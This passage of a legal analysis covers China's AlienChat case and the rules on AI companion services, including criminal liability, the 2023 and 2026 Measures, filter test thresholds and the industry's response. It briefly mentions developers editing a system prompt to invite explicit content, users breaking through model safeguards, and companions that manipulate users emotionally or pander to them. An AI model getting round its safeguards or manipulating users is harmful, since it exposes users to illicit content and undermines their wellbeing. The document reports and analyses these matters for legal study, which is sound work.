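Article 17 requires services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" to complete a security assessment and a filing about their algorithms (Library of Congress translation, 2023). An earlier draft had required an assessment before any public launch. The narrower final wording may not cover private conversations with a fictional character. Regulators' rules from 2018 apply the phrase to forums, chat rooms and other channels for public expression. AC let authors offer characters to other users, which is a little closer to a public channel. The first court ruled that the assessment and filing were compulsory,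 but the press accounts do not explain how it interpreted the phrase. A cautious developer would now assume that a companion app needs both.

Article 21 sets out the penalties. Authorities first apply existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws provide no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the fault by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the circumstances are serious, they can suspend the service. Conduct that amounts to a crime leads to prosecution.

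### The rules in force while AlienChat was running

| Date | Rules | AC |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Rules on "deep synthesis", an earlier term for AI-generated media, take effect | |
| April 2023 | Regulators publish the draft of the 2023 Measures | |
| May 2023 | | Development begins |
| June 2023 | | The app goes on sale |
| July 2023 | Regulators issue the final 2023 Measures | Running |
| 15 August 2023 | The 2023 Measures take effect | Running |
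| February 2024 | A technical document sets out how to assess a service's safety | Running |
| April 2024 | | Arrests and shutdown |

AC therefore launched about two months before the Measures took effect, as Zhou said, and ran under them for about eight. Zhou also told Cao that developing and refining such technology takes time. Eight months may not be long enough to build a good filter, but a developer can delete a line from a system prompt in minutes.

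In its argument about timing, the defence also leaves out the deep synthesis rules. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's client guide, dates them to 10 January 2023, five months before the launch. The rules cover dialogue systems and require providers to review what users enter and what the system produces. AC reviewed only the characters' backgrounds. The press accounts do not mention the court relying on these rules, but the rules make it hard to argue that checking conversations was a new requirement.

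Developers also had a public warning. 解 and 赵 (2023) report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. The store told their developers that they lacked the licences the deep synthesis rules required. AC ran on an overseas model at the time, so its developers had good reason to check their own compliance.

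### Whether prison was the right response

Zhou argued that the authorities should have started with a warning or suggested corrections. The Measures partly support his argument. Article 3 provides for "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) supervision. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), a commentary by the accounting firm PwC, notes that the final Article 21 dropped the draft's fines and power to terminate a service. PwC interprets the change as a preference for first guiding providers to make corrections.

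A warning would also have been an easy way to test intent. The company could have changed the prompt within a day, and refusing to do so would have made its intent clear.

The first court answered that the defendants were industry insiders who knew about the Measures but neither assessed the service nor filed it with the authorities. An assessment would have shown officials the service in time to correct it, so developers who avoid one have weak grounds to complain that nobody warned them.

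But failing to file is an administrative breach and does not show that anyone wanted obscene text. Filing may also have been unrealistic. 全国网络安全标准化技术委员会's *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), a technical document issued that February, required providers who build on another firm's model to use one already filed with the authorities. AC's overseas model would almost certainly have failed that requirement, so the company would probably have had to rebuild the app on a Chinese model to comply.

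The first court has the stronger legal position, because neither Article 21, which refers crimes for prosecution, nor Article 363 requires a warning first. Zhou's argument is about how prosecutors and judges should use their discretion in a new field. It is persuasive for developers who were careless but weak for those who set out to sell sexual content, since someone who sold obscene books would not expect a warning first.

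The court could also have convicted the developers without sending them to prison. Chinese courts can suspend sentences of up to three years, as the Jinhua court did for the people who sold AI-generated pictures. The lead developer's four-year sentence was too long to suspend, but the second defendant's 18-month sentence was short enough to qualify. The press accounts do not explain why the court did not suspend it.

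### A developer who invites explicit content

The AC and Yuyao judgments both suggest that a developer who writes prompts inviting explicit content and charges for the service would be convicted of producing obscene material. Zhu Zhanglin, the Yuyao judge, told 法治日报 that "technological neutrality" did not protect such a developer.

The judgments give less guidance on how explicitly a developer must invite sexual content to be liable. Chinese law does not treat a work of artistic value as obscene merely because it has erotic content, so a writing tool that permits love scenes ought to be legally safer than one that promises explicit sex. The reported parts of the two judgments do not make that distinction.

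They also do not address free services. Article 363 requires a profit motive. Without one, prosecutors would have to use Article 364, which punishes disseminating obscene material with up to two years in prison but does not generally criminalise producing text. The appeal court's decision to add dissemination could matter more to the developer of a free app than it did to AC's defendants, whose sentences did not change.

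### A developer who leaves a permissive model poorly filtered

If a developer uses a model that readily writes sexual text, adds no encouragement and barely filters the replies, this breaches the 2023 Measures, but neither judgment shows that it amounts to producing obscene material. The Yuyao court tied producing to breaking through a model's safeguards, and the first court in Shanghai relied mainly on the changes to the system prompt.

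Article 286-1 of the Criminal Law fits this developer better. It punishes a network service provider that neglects its legal duties to keep its service secure and free of illegal information. Prosecutors must prove three things:

- The provider failed to perform a duty set by law or administrative regulation.
- A regulator ordered it to correct the failure, and it refused.
- Serious consequences followed, such as the wide spread of illegal information.

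The maximum sentence is three years. A 2019 judicial interpretation requires the order to be in writing, and courts must consider whether the provider was able to comply. It also sets the threshold for wide spread. For material other than video, this is 2,000 items, ten times the 200 articles or messages that are enough under Article 363.

This is close to the treatment Zhou wanted for his client. The press accounts mention no order to AC before the arrests, so prosecutors could hardly have used Article 286-1. But Article 286-1 does not protect people who deliberately commit a more serious offence, because a court that finds both offences must apply the heavier penalty.

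A careless developer also faces a greater risk of conviction after learning what the service produces. Under the 2010 interpretation on online pornography, a website operator who knowingly lets other people post obscene material can be guilty of disseminating it for profit. In 2016 a Beijing court convicted the video software company Kuaibo and its managers of this offence, although users had supplied the films. The court found that the company knew about the films, could have stopped them and let them spread for profit. Its chief executive, Wang Xin, was sentenced to three and a half years in prison.

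Prosecutors could try the same argument against a developer who reads complaints about obscene replies and keeps collecting fees. The comparison is imperfect, because Kuaibo's users distributed existing films to one another, while a companion app generates new text for one person. The appeal court's reasons are not yet public. If it convicted AC's developers of disseminating because they tolerated the chats, careless developers face more legal risk than the first judgment suggested, but if it relied on the prompt, their risk has hardly changed.

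### A developer whose filters users defeat

A developer who installs working filters is in the best position of the three. Article 363 punishes only intentional acts, and filters are evidence that the developer did not want the result. The Yuyao court's reasoning about control also helps the developer, because the user breaks through the safeguards. Article 14 still requires the provider to block the method, deal with the user and report what happened.

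No filter stops everything, and the official tests allow for some failures. To pass the tests in the February 2024 document, a model has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. If 24,000 paying users, as many as AC had, each made one obscene request and 5% of the requests succeeded, the service would produce 1,200 obscene replies, six times the threshold for a conviction under Article 363. A court therefore could not use the number of items to distinguish a developer whose model passed the tests from AC's developers, and would have to rely on intent.

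The judgments do not define what counts as a working filter or how quickly a developer must respond when a method of defeating it becomes popular. A developer who learns of such a method, sees income rise and does nothing would soon look like an operator who tolerates obscene replies. Dated records of tests, complaints and repairs would be the best protection.

### What weight the judgment carries

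Unlike English and American courts, Chinese courts do not have to follow earlier judgments. The Supreme People's Court selects some decisions as *guiding cases*, which judges must take into account in similar cases. Judges may consider other decisions, including the AlienChat judgment, but do not have to follow them.

Under rules from 2020, judges searching for similar cases start with guiding cases, then move to other decisions of the Supreme People's Court, then to those of their province's high court, and finally to those of their own court and the court directly above it. If a prosecutor or defence lawyer cites a guiding case, the court must explain in its judgment whether it follows that case. It can respond less formally to arguments based on other cases.

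The AC judgment will therefore count most in the Shanghai districts whose appeals go to the same appeal court. A district judge there who departed from it would risk reversal. A court in Beijing or Guangdong is free to disagree. Xu Hao, the Beijing lawyer, told Cao after the first judgment that the case set a benchmark for companion services. That fairly describes its effect on the industry but overstates its legal force.

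Even a judge who wanted to follow the appeal court would need to know why it found dissemination. The Yuyao judgment comes from a lower court, but it may be more useful in argument because its judge has publicly explained the reasoning. The Supreme People's Court could make either case more influential by selecting it as a guiding case.

### New standards and the 2026 Measures

Providers now have more detailed instructions than AC's developers had. A national standard, 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers training data, model security and the safety measures around the model, and includes an annex on how to assess them. According to the South China Morning Post, providers must filter out illegal and harmful information, and their models must refuse questions clearly meant to elicit it.

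The standard grew out of the February 2024 document. In *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, 贾 describes that document as the first from a national body to set out what an AI safety assessment should contain, though it was not binding. The 2025 standard is also formally only recommended, as the "T" in GB/T 45654 indicates, but it still gives officials and courts a convenient way to judge what a careful provider would have done.

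The 2026 Measures deal with companion services directly and add to the 2023 Measures without replacing them. Article 2 covers services to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to the Japanese translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). AC would plainly have fallen within this scope. Latham & Watkins list customer service, work assistants and educational tools among the exclusions.

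Article 8 repeats the ban on obscene content and adds harms specific to companionship. 郭 (2026) reports in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* that it covers content encouraging suicide or self-harm, emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions, and excessive pandering that damages their real relationships. Zhou said the prompt changes were meant to make the companions livelier. Under the 2026 Measures, even that aim could cause trouble if the characters became too hard to leave.

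According to Latham & Watkins, the main duties are as follows:

| Subject | Duty |
|---|---|
| Assessment | Assess safety and report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, after major technical changes, and on reaching one million registered or 100,000 monthly active users |
| App stores | Check a service's assessment and filing before listing it |
| All minors | Offer no virtual partners or relatives; identify minors and give them a separate mode with time limits and parental controls |
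| Children under 14 | Obtain a guardian's consent for any other human-like service |
| Dependence | Make clear that the user is talking to AI, show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and let users leave easily |
| Danger to life | Intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |

The pre-launch assessment removes the doubt about Article 17 for companion apps, because it is required whether or not a service can influence public opinion. AC would have needed an assessment before it opened, even though it never came near the one-million threshold. The duty on app stores would have given them a reason to ask the company for it.

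If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a fault or commits a serious breach faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and an order to stop the service. The fine can reach 200,000 yuan if the breach endangers life or health and causes harm. The usual maximum of 100,000 yuan is less than 3% of what AC collected in membership fees. A company could treat such a fine as a business expense, so the order to stop the service is the more serious threat.

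The duties of a start-up that uses another firm's model are still not entirely clear. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the 2026 Measures need better definitions and do not properly identify whom they regulate. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. This distinction would be useful in a case like AlienChat's, where one company supplied the model and another wrote the instructions and dealt with the customers.

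### How the industry responded

The South China Morning Post reports that self-censorship has grown among AI developers since the arrests. Citing The Beijing News, it says some have expanded their lists of sensitive words, upgraded their firewalls and invited users to test their filters against pornographic and violent content. The report places these changes after the arrests but does not show that the case caused each of them. Longer word lists are an easy precaution but a crude one, since they can block a medical question while missing a sexual scene written in euphemisms.

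ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent went further and withdrew companion products in 2026, more likely because of the new rules than the AC case. Six days after the 2026 Measures took effect, a Xinhua commentary, *恪守向上向善 AI产业方能行稳致远*, presented some platforms' removal of their AI agents as a sign that the industry was accepting compliance. It does not mention AC. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) also connects users' losses to the July ban on services that lead to emotional dependence. Some users told the site they felt an "emotional void". ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that one woman, Li Linlin, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend.
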